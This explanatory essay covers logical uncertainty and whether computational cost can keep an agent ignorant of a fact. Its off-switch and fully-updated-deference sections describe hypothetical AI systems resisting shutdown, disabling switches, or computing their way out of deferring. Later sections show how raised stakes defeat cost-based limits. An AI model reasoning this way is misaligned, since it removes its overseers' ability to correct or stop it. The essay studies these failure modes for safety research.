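# Whether computational cost can keep an agent from knowing a logical fact

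## What does it mean not to know a logical fact?

The decimal digit of pi in position 10^100 is either even or odd, and the definition of pi determines which. Anyone who has the definition needs no further information to find the answer, since standard formulas can produce the digits from it. They only need to do the calculation, but the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) remarks in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that, as far as he knows, nobody has the computing resources to finish it in a reasonable time.

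The parity of that digit is a *logical fact*, a truth that calculation or proof can settle without further observation. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about such a fact that comes from not having done the reasoning. Decision theorists sometimes use a distant digit of pi as a *logical coin*, a logical fact with two possible answers that stands in for a coin toss. Some thought experiments, such as counterfactual mugging (a puzzle about whether to pay after losing a coin toss), and some proposed designs for artificial agents work only while the agent does not know the answer. One way to keep the agent ignorant is to pick a fact that takes a lot of computation to settle. A powerful enough agent might compute it anyway, and how serious this problem is depends on what the agent's ignorance consists of.

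### Zero or one

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways someone could know a computer's algorithm but be unsure of its output. They might not know the input because it came from a coin toss they didn't see. Or they might know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it, which could be to compute the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi. Thinking alone can't reveal how the coin landed, but it is enough to find the digit. A modern laptop finds that digit almost at once, so the example applies only to someone without a computer. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, in a paper announced in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly describe a logically uncertain reasoner as one that can reason as if it knows a programming language and a program without knowing what the program outputs.

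Probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Let φ be the statement that the digit is even, and suppose that φ is true. A mathematical truth follows from any premise, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. By the laws of probability, if A implies B then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). The agent must therefore be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, which means that Pr(φ) = 1. If φ is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1, so Pr(φ) = 0. Either way, the agent cannot assign φ a probability of 1/2 or any other value between 0 and 1.

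Yuan derives the same conclusion from the axioms. If logically equivalent statements must have equal probabilities, and a trivial truth has probability 1, then every provable statement has probability 1, because it is equivalent to the trivial truth. An agent that satisfied these rules would know every consequence of what it knows, an idealisation called *logical omniscience*.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that several people have proposed relaxing the rules by suspending Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) until somebody has proved that A implies B. That leaves open which probabilities to assign before the proof is found, which is the main problem. There is also a serious argument for keeping the rules. An agent whose probabilities break them is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that it regards as acceptable and that together lose money whatever happens. If the digit is in fact odd, an agent that pays 50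 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is even is certain to lose its money. But only a bookmaker who had done the calculation could know to sell it that ticket rather than the opposite one, so the argument that the agent is irrational seems rather weak.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, states that no computable probability distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. An agent that runs on a computer and assigns probabilities to all statements of arithmetic will therefore break the rules of probability somewhere.

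An agent that doesn't know a logical fact may still have to bet on it. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this difficulty in 1967 with the example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory of personal probability, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox. He leaned towards paradox, as the longer quotation in *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) shows. In his reply, the philosopher Ian Hacking treated the digit of pi as one instance of an entirely general problem.

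People can bet sensibly on such things. Most would give each value of the distant digit a probability of about 1/10, and so give "even" about 1/2, although nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly distributed in the long run. Yuan's other example is a large number N that no one has tested for divisibility. A reasonable first guess is that it is prime with probability 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Garrabrant and colleagues collect standards for judging such guesses. A reasoner that knows two statements exclude each other should give them probabilities that sum to at most 1, even before it can evaluate either. A reasoner that was almost certain, for no reason, that the digit in position 10^100 is a 9 would deserve suspicion. So some bets on logical facts are better than others, even though nearly all of them violate the laws of probability when those laws are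 applied strictly.

### Impossible worlds

An agent that gives 1/2 to "even" and 1/2 to "odd" for a digit of pi is giving half its confidence to something that is true in no possible world. In the usual philosophical model of knowledge, an agent knows whatever holds in every possible world that its information leaves open. Pi has the same digits in all of them, so the model implies that the agent knows every digit. Jaakko Hintikka had advocated this model since 1962, and in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1989) he acknowledged that this consequence seems to be a grave objection to it.

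The usual solution is to allow *impossible worlds*, in which some laws of logic or mathematics fail. The digit is even in one world and odd in another, and an agent that has not done the calculation can rule out neither. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* formalizes this with a set W of ordinary possible worlds and a set W′ of worlds the agent considers possible, which may include worlds outside W. A list of formulas specifies what is true in each of these extra worlds, and the list need not obey the laws of logic. Logical validity still depends only on the ordinary worlds, so the agent's limitations do not change the laws of logic.

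The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009, revised in 2023) describes a dilemma about how much logic the extra worlds should obey. If they obey none, the model does little more than list the sentences that the agent happens to accept. If they obey some weaker logic, the agent knows everything that follows by that logic, which is still omniscience on a smaller scale. The philosopher Mark Jago tries to avoid both problems by excluding obvious impossibilities, such as 0 being equal to 1, and admitting subtle ones. One problem with his proposal, according to the encyclopedia, is that the length of a proof may be a poor guide to how obvious its conclusion is.

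A later approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Rasmussen and to Bjerring and Skipper, describes how an agent's state changes as it reasons. If A follows from what the agent knows in n steps, then after some n-step chain of reasoning it comes to know A, and it discards the impossible worlds that the chain has eliminated. This version is the most useful for this report because n roughly measures how much computation the agent needs. The measure is rough because the model guarantees that some n-step chain exists but leaves out the effort of finding it among the useless ones. That effort is small for a digit of pi, which the agent can compute by a mechanical procedure, but can be large for a conjecture.

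Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), thinks that impossible worlds misdescribe the problem. He points out that "credence" is a theorist's word. We observe people saying "I don't know the 12th digit of pi", miscounting their change, or blundering at chess, but we don't observe them giving less than full credence to a necessary truth. Some of these cases are about words. A man outside in a T-shirt may be sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but say he doesn't know if it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The two temperatures are the same, and his doubt is about the Fahrenheit scale.

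The chess blunder is hard to treat that way. A player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Someone then explains where the bishop can go, and that the player has two replies, each of which loses. The player learns nothing new from this, having already known where the bishop could go. If the player had given some credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe, we should be able to say what that situation was like, such as whether the bishop was unable to move, or able to move but harmless. Schwarz finds no plausible answer, and concludes that the player's problem is "one of access, not ignorance". The player had the information but had not put it together.

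Schwarz is not much happier with the main rival theory, which goes back to David Lewis. In that theory, a mind stores its information in separate fragments. A typical player can combine two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, but fails at seven or eight. Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. He would prefer a theory of how agents retrieve information in the format a task requires, but he is not sure that a simple one exists.

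The criticism is only a limited problem for betting, because an agent can assign half its probability to "the world where the digit is even" and half to its counterpart, using them as labels without asking what else is true there. It matters more for explaining how computational limits affect knowledge, since labels do not explain when or how an agent gets from 1/2 to certainty. Computer science has at least the beginnings of an explanation. In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, Abramsky (2014) asks why anyone computes at all, given that the program and its input already imply the output. He answers that a program with its input describes the output *implicitly*, while the written-out number is *explicit* knowledge of it. Computation converts the implicit form into the explicit one, and the resources it needs are measured in steps and workspace. Abramsky presents this as a sketch and says that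 no established theory supports it. Still, it gives a reasonably precise description of the ignorance. An agent that does not know the parity of the distant digit has it in implicit form but has not done the computation that would make it explicit.

### Uncomputed, unobserved, undecidable

A *hidden variable* here is a quantity whose value must stay unknown to the agent for a design to work as intended. An agent might not know such a value for three different reasons, and the amount of computation needed to find it is a barrier in only one of them.

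An agent may not know a logical fact because it hasn't done the calculation, as with a distant digit of pi. It only has to carry out the remaining steps, so more speed, memory or time would bring it closer to the answer.

An agent may fail to know a fact because the evidence is unavailable to it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. They call a variable observable for an agent at a given decision if the agent has immediate access to it when it decides, and latent otherwise. For example, an AI weather reporter might receive readings of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not of sunshine. It can guess at the sunshine from the other readings, and a better reasoner may guess better, but past a certain point only a new instrument will help. In a footnote, Friedl and colleagues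 set aside the possibility that one agent knows more because it has more computing power, and they assume that all agents make optimal use of their models of the world. This is close to assuming logical omniscience, and it lets them study missing evidence on its own.

An agent may also not know a logical fact because no procedure can decide the question from what the agent has. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, then no proof from those axioms establishes that it is. An agent confined to them would therefore never find such a proof, however much hardware it had. It could adopt the consistency of arithmetic as a further axiom, but that would add an assumption rather than finish a calculation. Ordinary probability theory can handle this case. As Yuan explains, an agent whose probabilities obey all the axioms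 of probability can still be unsure whether arithmetic is consistent, and can update when it comes to believe that it is. Such an agent must, however, be certain of the digits of pi.

Garrabrant and colleagues observe that in practice reasoners usually face empirical and logical uncertainty at once. An agent that has searched for a proof without success also can't always tell whether the proof is very long or doesn't exist. But a designer who chooses the hidden variable can usually tell whether it stays hidden because the agent lacks evidence or only because calculating it takes too much computation.

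### The objection

Suppose the secrecy rests on price. The case against the design then runs as follows, with X for the hidden variable:

1. The design works only while the agent does not know X.
2. X follows from what the agent already has.
3. Enough resources suffice to derive X.
4. Therefore the design fails for an agent with enough resources.

A comment in the forum discussion *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* makes a similar point. The commenter suggests that the whole point of a logical coin may be that it is harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. If the coin were as easy as whether 1 equals 1, the agent would have worked it out in advance and had no reason to commit to a bargain over it. The comment concerns a coin that is too easy for a particular agent, and the objection extends this to growing agents, for which more and more coins become too easy.

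Premise 1 needs a reason why anyone would build a design that depends on an agent not knowing a logical fact. The premise could also be false of an agent that computes X but chooses its policy as if it hadn't, because X wouldn't affect what the agent does.

Premise 2 is true of any logical coin, so a designer who wants to deny it has to hide something other than a logical coin. What could replace ignorance that depends on how much computation the answer requires?

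Premise 3 is true of every digit of pi, but it doesn't specify how much computation is "enough". That could be a week on a laptop or more computation than any physical machine could perform. Whether a designer can keep an agent from knowing a fact in practice depends on how hard the designer can make that single fact to compute, and on how long it stays hard as machines and algorithms improve.

The step to the conclusion also has a gap. Under premise 3, the agent *can* derive X, but the design fails only if the agent *does*. Savage's bettor could compute the digit but would be foolish to do so for a small prize, so the argument needs an account of when a rational agent declines to compute. The objection could also be too mild, because an agent might learn the answer, or enough of it to act on, without doing the calculation. The design may then fail well before the agent has the resources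 that premise 3 requires. Even if every step holds, conclusion 4 applies only to agents with enough resources, so the objection's reach depends on whether the designer has to deal with any such agent.

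## Why would a design need an agent to stay ignorant of one?

Knowing more normally helps a decision-maker and at worst makes no difference, so designs that need an agent to stay ignorant are unusual. Examples include a wager, a bargain and an off switch for AI systems.

### Paying after losing a bet on pi

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the parity of the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega announces that the digit is 8 and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid in the even case.

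Consider an agent that has to settle its policy before it knows the digit. At even odds, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that has computed the digit and found it to be even makes a different comparison. Paying costs $100, refusing costs nothing, and the $10,000 belongs to a case that it now knows to be impossible, so it refuses. But an agent that would refuse on finding an even digit doesn't get the prize when the digit is odd either. On average it does $4,950 worse than an agent that pays.

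A rough idea of the digit isn't enough to change the agent's decision. If the agent assigns probability p to the digit being odd, agreeing to pay has an expected value of 10,000p − 100(1 − p) dollars, which is positive whenever p is above 1/101. The agent should therefore agree to pay unless it is about 99% sure that the digit is even.

Omega's prediction is harder to define when it uses pi instead of a coin. The 10,001st digit is 5, so no correct calculation could show an agent that this digit is even. In Nesov's solution, Omega edits a copy of the agent's program. It finds the step that computes whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with the opposite answer, and runs the rest. If the edited program pays $100, the real agent gets its $10,000.

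A commenter objected that there may be no correct way to make this edit, since nobody can say what an agent would do if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that most of an agent's knowledge doesn't depend on a distant digit of pi, so Omega can change that belief without disturbing much else, whereas the parity of 1 affects almost everything. The same commenter suggested an easier version in which Omega predicts what the agent would do if someone *told* it that the digit was even. Omega can find the objective answer by running the agent's program on that input. But as a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out, an agent that checked the claim would discover that the digit was odd. In this version, both Omega's prediction and the agent's willingness to pay depend on the agent staying ignorant.

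### A weak agent that writes a strong one

The post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* divides the problem between an agent that can't compute the millionth digit of pi and one that can. An AI without enough computing power to find the digit has to write a program, P. Later, P will face Omega's request with as much computing power as it needs, and the AI will keep P's winnings or bear its losses. The AI only has to decide whether P should pay if Omega asks, which is equivalent to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each parity a probability of 1/2 should take the bet, so it should write P to pay. Once P has calculated the digit, paying will look like giving up $100 because of a mathematical fact as certain as 2 + 2 = 4.

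*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes the resulting conflict between a strong agent and its weaker designer. A weak agent should agree to pay, and a strong agent that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But a weak agent that has to write a strong one will write one that pays.

The workshop notes contrast this with a straight bet on the digit, where an agent should calculate the digit before deciding. With the same stakes, an agent that calculates first takes the straight bet only when the digit is odd, which raises its expected winnings by $50, from $4,950 to $5,000. In counterfactual mugging, calculating the digit and then acting on the result reduces the agent's expected winnings from $4,950 to zero. A rule to always compute digits of pi, or never to compute them, would therefore fail in one of the two situations.

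Some people doubt that P should pay. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that logical facts differ from ordinary observations. An agent that sees a coin land tails learns which of several possible worlds it is in, but it can still care about the others. If it computes a digit of pi, it learns that worlds with a different digit were never possible, so the commenter tentatively concluded that it shouldn't pay. This is a reasonable position for P, but it doesn't help the weak AI, which has to write P before it can tell which of the two worlds is impossible.

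### A bargain between opposed agents

In Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Omega computes the millionth digit of pi and uses it to decide what kind of universe to make and which of two agents will control it. One agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and the other wants as many staples.

| Millionth digit | Agent in control | What the universe can produce |
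|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximizer | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples |
| Even | Staples maximizer | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |

Whichever agent gets control, the universe is much better suited to the other's goal. Before they know the digit, both would gain from a deal in which the agent in control hands the universe to the other. The deal replaces the paperclip maximizer's half chance of 10^10 paperclips with a half chance of 10^20, which raises the expected number from 5 × 10^9 to 5 × 10^19. The staples maximizer gains by the same factor.

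Now suppose the digit is odd and the paperclip maximizer has checked it. It would lose 10^10 paperclips by handing over the universe and gain nothing. The staples maximizer argues that the paperclip maximizer should hand it over anyway, because it would have agreed to before it knew the digit. Wei Dai doesn't say who is right. If the staples maximizer is right, he wonders whether the principle goes so far that an agent must also honour the deals it would have made if it hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staples maximizer is wrong, he asks whether the two should have refused the deal even before they knew the digit.

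One commenter on the post compared this to a prisoner's dilemma. While neither agent knows whether it will be the winner or the loser, both do better if they cooperate than if they both refuse. Once they know, the winner chooses between 10^10 and nothing, and the loser has nothing to offer. Learning the digit thus seems to make an agent's prospects worse *whatever the digit is*, which the commenter thought couldn't be right. This result is less strange if we think of the deal as insurance. Homeowners can insure against fire because nobody knows whose house will burn down. If everyone could look this up, people whose houses were safe wouldn't buy insurance, and nobody would sell it to the rest.

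The deal can fail even if only one of the agents can do the calculation. If the staples maximizer has secretly found that the digit is odd, it knows it is the loser and will be glad to sign. If it has found that the digit is even, it will refuse. A paperclip maximizer that suspects this should treat the other agent's willingness to sign as evidence that the digit is odd, in which case it shouldn't sign. Several commenters noted that each agent also has to expect that the other would keep the deal if their positions were reversed.

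Wei Dai gives a more practical example, in which two people are jointly building an AI and negotiating over its goals. They don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will serve each of them. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, or let the AI work out a fair bargain later, when it knows more. The weights they choose now will probably turn out to be wrong. But if they wait, the AI may discover that one of them is in a much stronger position, and that person will no longer have a selfish reason to share the risk.

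### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent whose ignorance serves as a safety measure. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, where U is negative if the action would do harm. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows U. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or *defer* by proposing the action and letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

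A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average weighted by the robot's probabilities. Without deferring, the robot can get only max(E[U], 0), the better of acting and switching off. Its gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose that U is +10 or −10 at even odds. Acting at once and switching off are each worth 0 on average. If the robot defers, the human allows the action when U is +10, which yields 10, and prevents it when U is −10, which yields 0, so deferring is worth 5 on average. If the robot learns U, it no longer gains anything by deferring, because it can get the same 10 by acting when U is +10 and the same 0 by switching itself off when U is −10.

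The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, from 1 when it is 90% sure that the action is good to 0.1 when it is 99% sure. With a perfectly rational human, even these small gains are enough to make the robot defer. But if the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, deferring beats acting only while the robot is less than 95% sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot that is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly shows, in a different model, that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

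The robot's reason to defer also depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If lightning were as likely as a person to trigger the switch, whatever U was, the robot would learn nothing by waiting. The robot has to care about the human's utility too, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building such an AI as a difficult open problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the model in their conclusion, which is that the robot can learn about U only from the human's use of the switch. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn U from them, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of other sources as a third condition for deference, in addition to the robot being properly uncertain and the human being sufficiently rational.

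Giving the robot as little information as possible doesn't always work. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the AI may each see only part of the situation. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two its code is for. Running old code on the new system does little harm, but running new code on the old system crashes the computer. Under the best joint plan, the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives an average payoff of 1.75, compared with 1 if it always asks.

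Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI observes everything the human observes, there is an optimal plan in which it never defers. But they found games in which taking information away from the AI makes it defer *less*, so keeping an AI ignorant doesn't guarantee that it will defer.

### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns the worry about other sources of information into an objection to using uncertainty as a safety measure. Suppose an AI thinks U₁, U₂ and U₃ are equally likely to be its true utility function. It begins to pursue U₁, sees its programmers reaching for the off switch, and concludes that U₁ is wrong. It could now guess between U₂ and U₃, look for a compromise, or shut down and leave the matter to people, who know the true goal. If a compromise would score 40 out of 100 by either function, and people would score 60 by the true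 one, the AI should shut down, even though it is more capable than they are.

But the AI could also avoid being shut down, gather evidence until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that function itself. If it expects to score 90 by doing this, it will prefer this plan to shutting down. The prospect of learning later gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

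According to Arbital, designers can't keep an AI deferring to people by making the true function impossible to learn. The AI defers only if it believes that people's actions are well suited to the true function, and in that case it can learn the function by watching them. If their actions reveal nothing about the function, it has no reason to defer. Uncertainty that the AI can never resolve doesn't help either, since the AI will eventually average over the remaining possibilities and act as if the average were a fixed goal.

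Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, has replied to the objection. He advocates *assistance games*, in which an AI tries to maximize a person's utility function while working out what that function is. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell argues that "keep running and gather evidence" is itself an action people might object to, perhaps because it uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line. He concludes that the AI should let people decide whether it takes that action too, unless it is already certain what they would decide.

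Russell also thinks the objection assumes a badly chosen prior (the probabilities the AI starts with). An AI can become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior ruled out the true one, for example by allowing only paperclips in various colours. If the prior excluded the true goal but included one that differed from it by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve on their own.

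Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when it expects further evidence to be worth less than the resources needed to gather it, which may be long before it is certain. The AI can foresee this and will protect itself in the meantime. He believes that any learning rule people currently know how to write would settle on something far from human values. If someone found a rule that worked, the AI would be safe because it had the right goal, but it still wouldn't let anyone switch it off.

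Astral Codex Ten suggests, rightly it seems, that the two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong picture of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's answer gives reasons to expect learning to go well, but no reason for a fully informed AI to defer. He acknowledges that an AI certain of what the human will decide is indifferent between asking and not asking. The objection therefore still stands for anyone who wants an off switch in case the learning goes wrong.

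### When U is the result of a calculation

In the off-switch game, the robot lacks evidence about U because U depends on the human's preferences. Suppose instead that the robot has a complete definition of U, and that the action is worth +10 if a very long program outputs 1 and −10 if it outputs 0. The formula gives the same results as before. The robot gains 5 by deferring at even odds, and nothing once it has run the program.

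The robot has to watch people, ask questions or run experiments to learn about their preferences, and its designers can restrict these activities or at least notice them. But it needs only hardware and time to run a program, so it could resolve its uncertainty and avoid shutdown without collecting any new evidence. As a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* remarked, settling a logical question can amount to settling what the agent's utility function is.

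It is also less clear why the robot should consult the human. People have at least some idea of their own preferences, but they don't automatically know what a long program will output. A human who hasn't run the program and can't judge its output some other way gives the robot no information about that output. If the human has run it, the robot can run it too and will then know everything relevant that the human knows.

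The designer can choose how much the calculation costs. If the human is perfectly reliable, deferring is worth 5, and computing U before acting is worth 5 minus the cost, so any cost is enough to make the robot defer. If the human makes mistakes 5% of the time, deferring is worth only 4.5, and the robot will do the calculation if it costs less than 0.5. A real system would probably have to combine observation and calculation. Arbital describes an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and output what people value. An AI with such a function would need data about the universe before it could calculate anything.

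### What the cases have in common

In all these cases, the agent behaves as the designer wants because it considers more than one answer possible. In the wager and the bargain, the possible gain outweighs the possible loss at even odds, but an agent that knows it is in the losing case sees only the loss. The off switch differs because deferring to a reliable human never loses anything. The robot defers because the human can tell whether it should act or switch itself off, and it can't. Once it knows U, it can make the right choice alone.

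Whether an agent has its own reason to stay ignorant depends on which fact is hidden. Suppose an agent knows it will refuse to pay Omega if it finds that the digit of pi is even. Before it calculates, it should be willing to pay up to $4,950 to avoid finding out. A robot with an off switch has no such motive. The only drawback of learning U is the calculation required, and the robot gains from knowing U if the human sometimes makes mistakes. A designer can therefore expect an agent to cooperate in keeping a digit of pi hidden from itself, but not in keeping U hidden.

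The ignorance also has to last for different lengths of time. In the wager and the bargain, it has to last only until the agent commits to a policy, after which the agent can compute the digit, as the program P does. An agent that chooses its policy updatelessly, by its prior and regardless of what it learns later, might not need to be ignorant at all. The robot has to remain uncertain about U for as long as people might want to use the off switch, and its computing power may grow during that time.

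## When does a rational agent decline to compute?

A designer who relies on computational cost hopes that an agent will choose not to compute the hidden fact, as Savage's bettor should when the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage doubted that a theory of rational choice could allow for the cost of thinking. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) presents a model that includes this cost, and in which an agent can have good reason to stay ignorant.

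### Paying for a program

In this model, an agent chooses a program rather than an action. Formally, the program is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It receives an input and produces an action. It also has a *complexity*, which could be its running time, the memory it uses, its size, or how hard it is to think of. The agent's utility depends on the payoff from the action and on the complexity of the program. The expected utility of a program M is

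Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, M(s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where the sum runs over every combination of a state of the world s and an input t, M(s, t) is the action that the program produces, and C is the complexity. A rational agent picks the program with the highest total, so a slow program that is always right can lose to a fast one that sometimes gives up.

Halpern and Pass's main example is an agent that has to say whether a number is prime. It wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 if it passes. (They assume that the agent has no computer, since fast tests for primality exist.) Suppose it thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not. A guess is worth

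½ × $1,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $0,

so passing is better than guessing. A reliable method that costs c dollars is worth 1,000 − c, which is more than $1 only if c is below 999. If the calculation costs $1,200, the agent passes. It knows a method that would give it the answer, and it is right not to use it.

The agent has the most to gain from computing when both answers are equally likely. Halpern and Pass note that for a number chosen at random from those below 2^40, a program that always outputs "not prime" does almost as well as a perfect one. Only about 1 in 27 of these numbers is prime, so at the payoffs above this program earns about $925 on average. A reliable method is worth using only if it costs less than about $75. An agent that has no idea whether a distant digit of pi is even can't guess this well, so the calculation is worth more to it.

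The agent also compares every program it knows, including rough ones. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe an agent that runs a "quick-and-dirty" test and passes if the test doesn't finish soon. Suppose a complete method costs $1,500, and a rough test costs $5, settles 60% of numbers correctly and leaves the rest undecided. Running the rough test is worth

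0.6 × $1,000 + 0.4 × $1 − $5 = $595.40.

The agent never runs the complete method, but it still learns the answer for most numbers. The designer therefore has to find a fact that no method can settle with little computation. Choosing a fact for which the obvious method takes a lot of computation isn't enough, because another method may take much less.

The amount of computation needed to find out a single fact has to be defined carefully. For any number, either a program that just prints "prime" or one that just prints "not prime" is correct, and both are very short and take almost no computation to run. The same is true of the parity of a digit of pi. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, concludes that we can't meaningfully discuss uncertainty about a problem with only one input, because the best output is the truth. Halpern and Pass avoid this problem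 by making the agent uncertain about which program is right. Their model includes impossible worlds, such as states in which a composite number is prime, and the agent gives each state a probability. If the agent considers both answers equally likely, each short program has an expected value of zero, and the agent needs a longer program, which takes more computation, to get an answer it can trust.

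People seem to decline calculations for similar reasons. Halpern and Pass cite Samuelson and Zeckhauser's finding that when Harvard offered its professors new health-care options, older professors who already had a plan chose them much less often than new professors did. Someone who is fairly happy with a plan can reasonably decide that the alternatives aren't worth analysing. A new professor with no plan to fall back on is more likely to find the analysis worthwhile.

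### What a calculation is worth

The *value of computation* is the expected gain from acting after a calculation instead of before it, leaving out the cost of the calculation. If X is the unknown fact and u(a, X) is the payoff from action a, the value of finding X is

V = E[max u(a, X)] − max E[u(a, X)],

where each maximum is over the actions open to the agent. The first term is the average payoff of an agent that learns X and then picks the best action. The second is the best it can do without learning X. In the primality example V is 1,000 − 1 = $999, and the agent should compute if V is greater than c. The formula has the same form as the robot's gain from deferring to a human in the off-switch game, because the robot is in effect letting the human supply the answer.

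Other writers include the cost in the definition. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, define the *expected value of computation* as the gain minus the cost, and their agent stops thinking when this is zero or less. They call the value of an instant and complete calculation the *expected value of perfect computation*, which corresponds to V. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald also subtracted the cost in their theory of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about which calculations to carry out. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent continues optimally afterwards, minus the cost of the whole sequence of computations.

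The definitions lead to the same choice if the agent applies them to the complete calculation. Keeping V and c separate makes it easier to see how computational cost can fail to keep the agent from computing, because better hardware and algorithms lower c, while higher stakes raise V.

Suppose someone multiplies every payoff in the primality example by a million and leaves the cost of the calculation alone. A right answer now earns $1 billion and passing earns $1 million. A guess at even odds is still worth nothing. The agent should compute if

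1,000,000,000 − c > 1,000,000,

or in other words if c is below $999 million. The threshold has risen by the same factor as the payoffs, so the $1,200 calculation that the agent sensibly avoided before is now a trivial expense. The agent would also change its mind if the stakes stayed the same and the price of computing fell to a millionth of what it was.

Whether a calculation is worth doing therefore depends on the decision. In the straight bet on a digit of pi, the $50 gain from calculating first becomes $50 million if the bet is a million times larger. With a human who makes mistakes 5% of the time, the same increase in stakes raises the robot's gain from calculating U for itself from 0.5 to 500,000. The difficulty of calculating U may protect the off switch in small decisions but may not in large ones, where people most need it to work.

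A penalty for long computation can easily be mistaken for a firm limit, but it deters an agent only if it is large enough relative to the payoffs. In their formal version of the primality example, Halpern and Pass represent a hard deadline of 2^20 steps by subtracting 10 from the utility of any program that takes longer. A right answer is worth 10 and a pass is worth 1, so a program that overruns can't get more than 0 and the agent does better to pass. But if the payoffs rise by a factor of a million while the penalty stays at 10, a late right answer is worth 9,999,990 and a pass is worth 1,000,000, so the agent will ignore the deadline.

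Halpern and colleagues contrast this approach with another, in which computation doesn't reduce the agent's utility but the agent can do only a limited amount of it, for example because it has a fixed number of internal states. Higher stakes don't help an agent that has reached such a limit, but they give it a reason to look for more hardware, so the limit holds only while the agent can't get more.

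### A hint that carries no information

Being told something can also reduce the computation an agent has to do. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1 million. The combination has 40 binary digits, so there are 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possibilities. The agent has time to try 2^20 (about a million) of them. Its chance of opening the safe is therefore 2^20 / 2^40 = 2^−20, and its expected winnings are about 95 cents.

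If the agent learns the first 20 digits of the combination, only 2^20 possibilities remain and it has time to try them all. It is certain to open the safe, so its expected winnings rise to $1 million.

The usual way to value information is to ask how much better an agent can expect to do once it has updated its probabilities. If the only relevant question is which number is in the safe, the hint has no value, because each of the 1,000 numbers has a probability of 0.001 both before and after it. Halpern and Pass get the sensible answer by applying the same measure to a larger set of questions, including what each program would output and how long it would take. The agent learns from the hint which programs will open the safe in time, so the hint is worth almost the whole million.

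The hint has a similar effect if the agent has unlimited time but has to pay for each attempt. On average, it will find the combination after trying about half the possible combinations. The search is therefore worthwhile only if each attempt costs less than about $0.0000018 without the hint, or about $1.90 with it. Each digit the agent learns doubles this limit.

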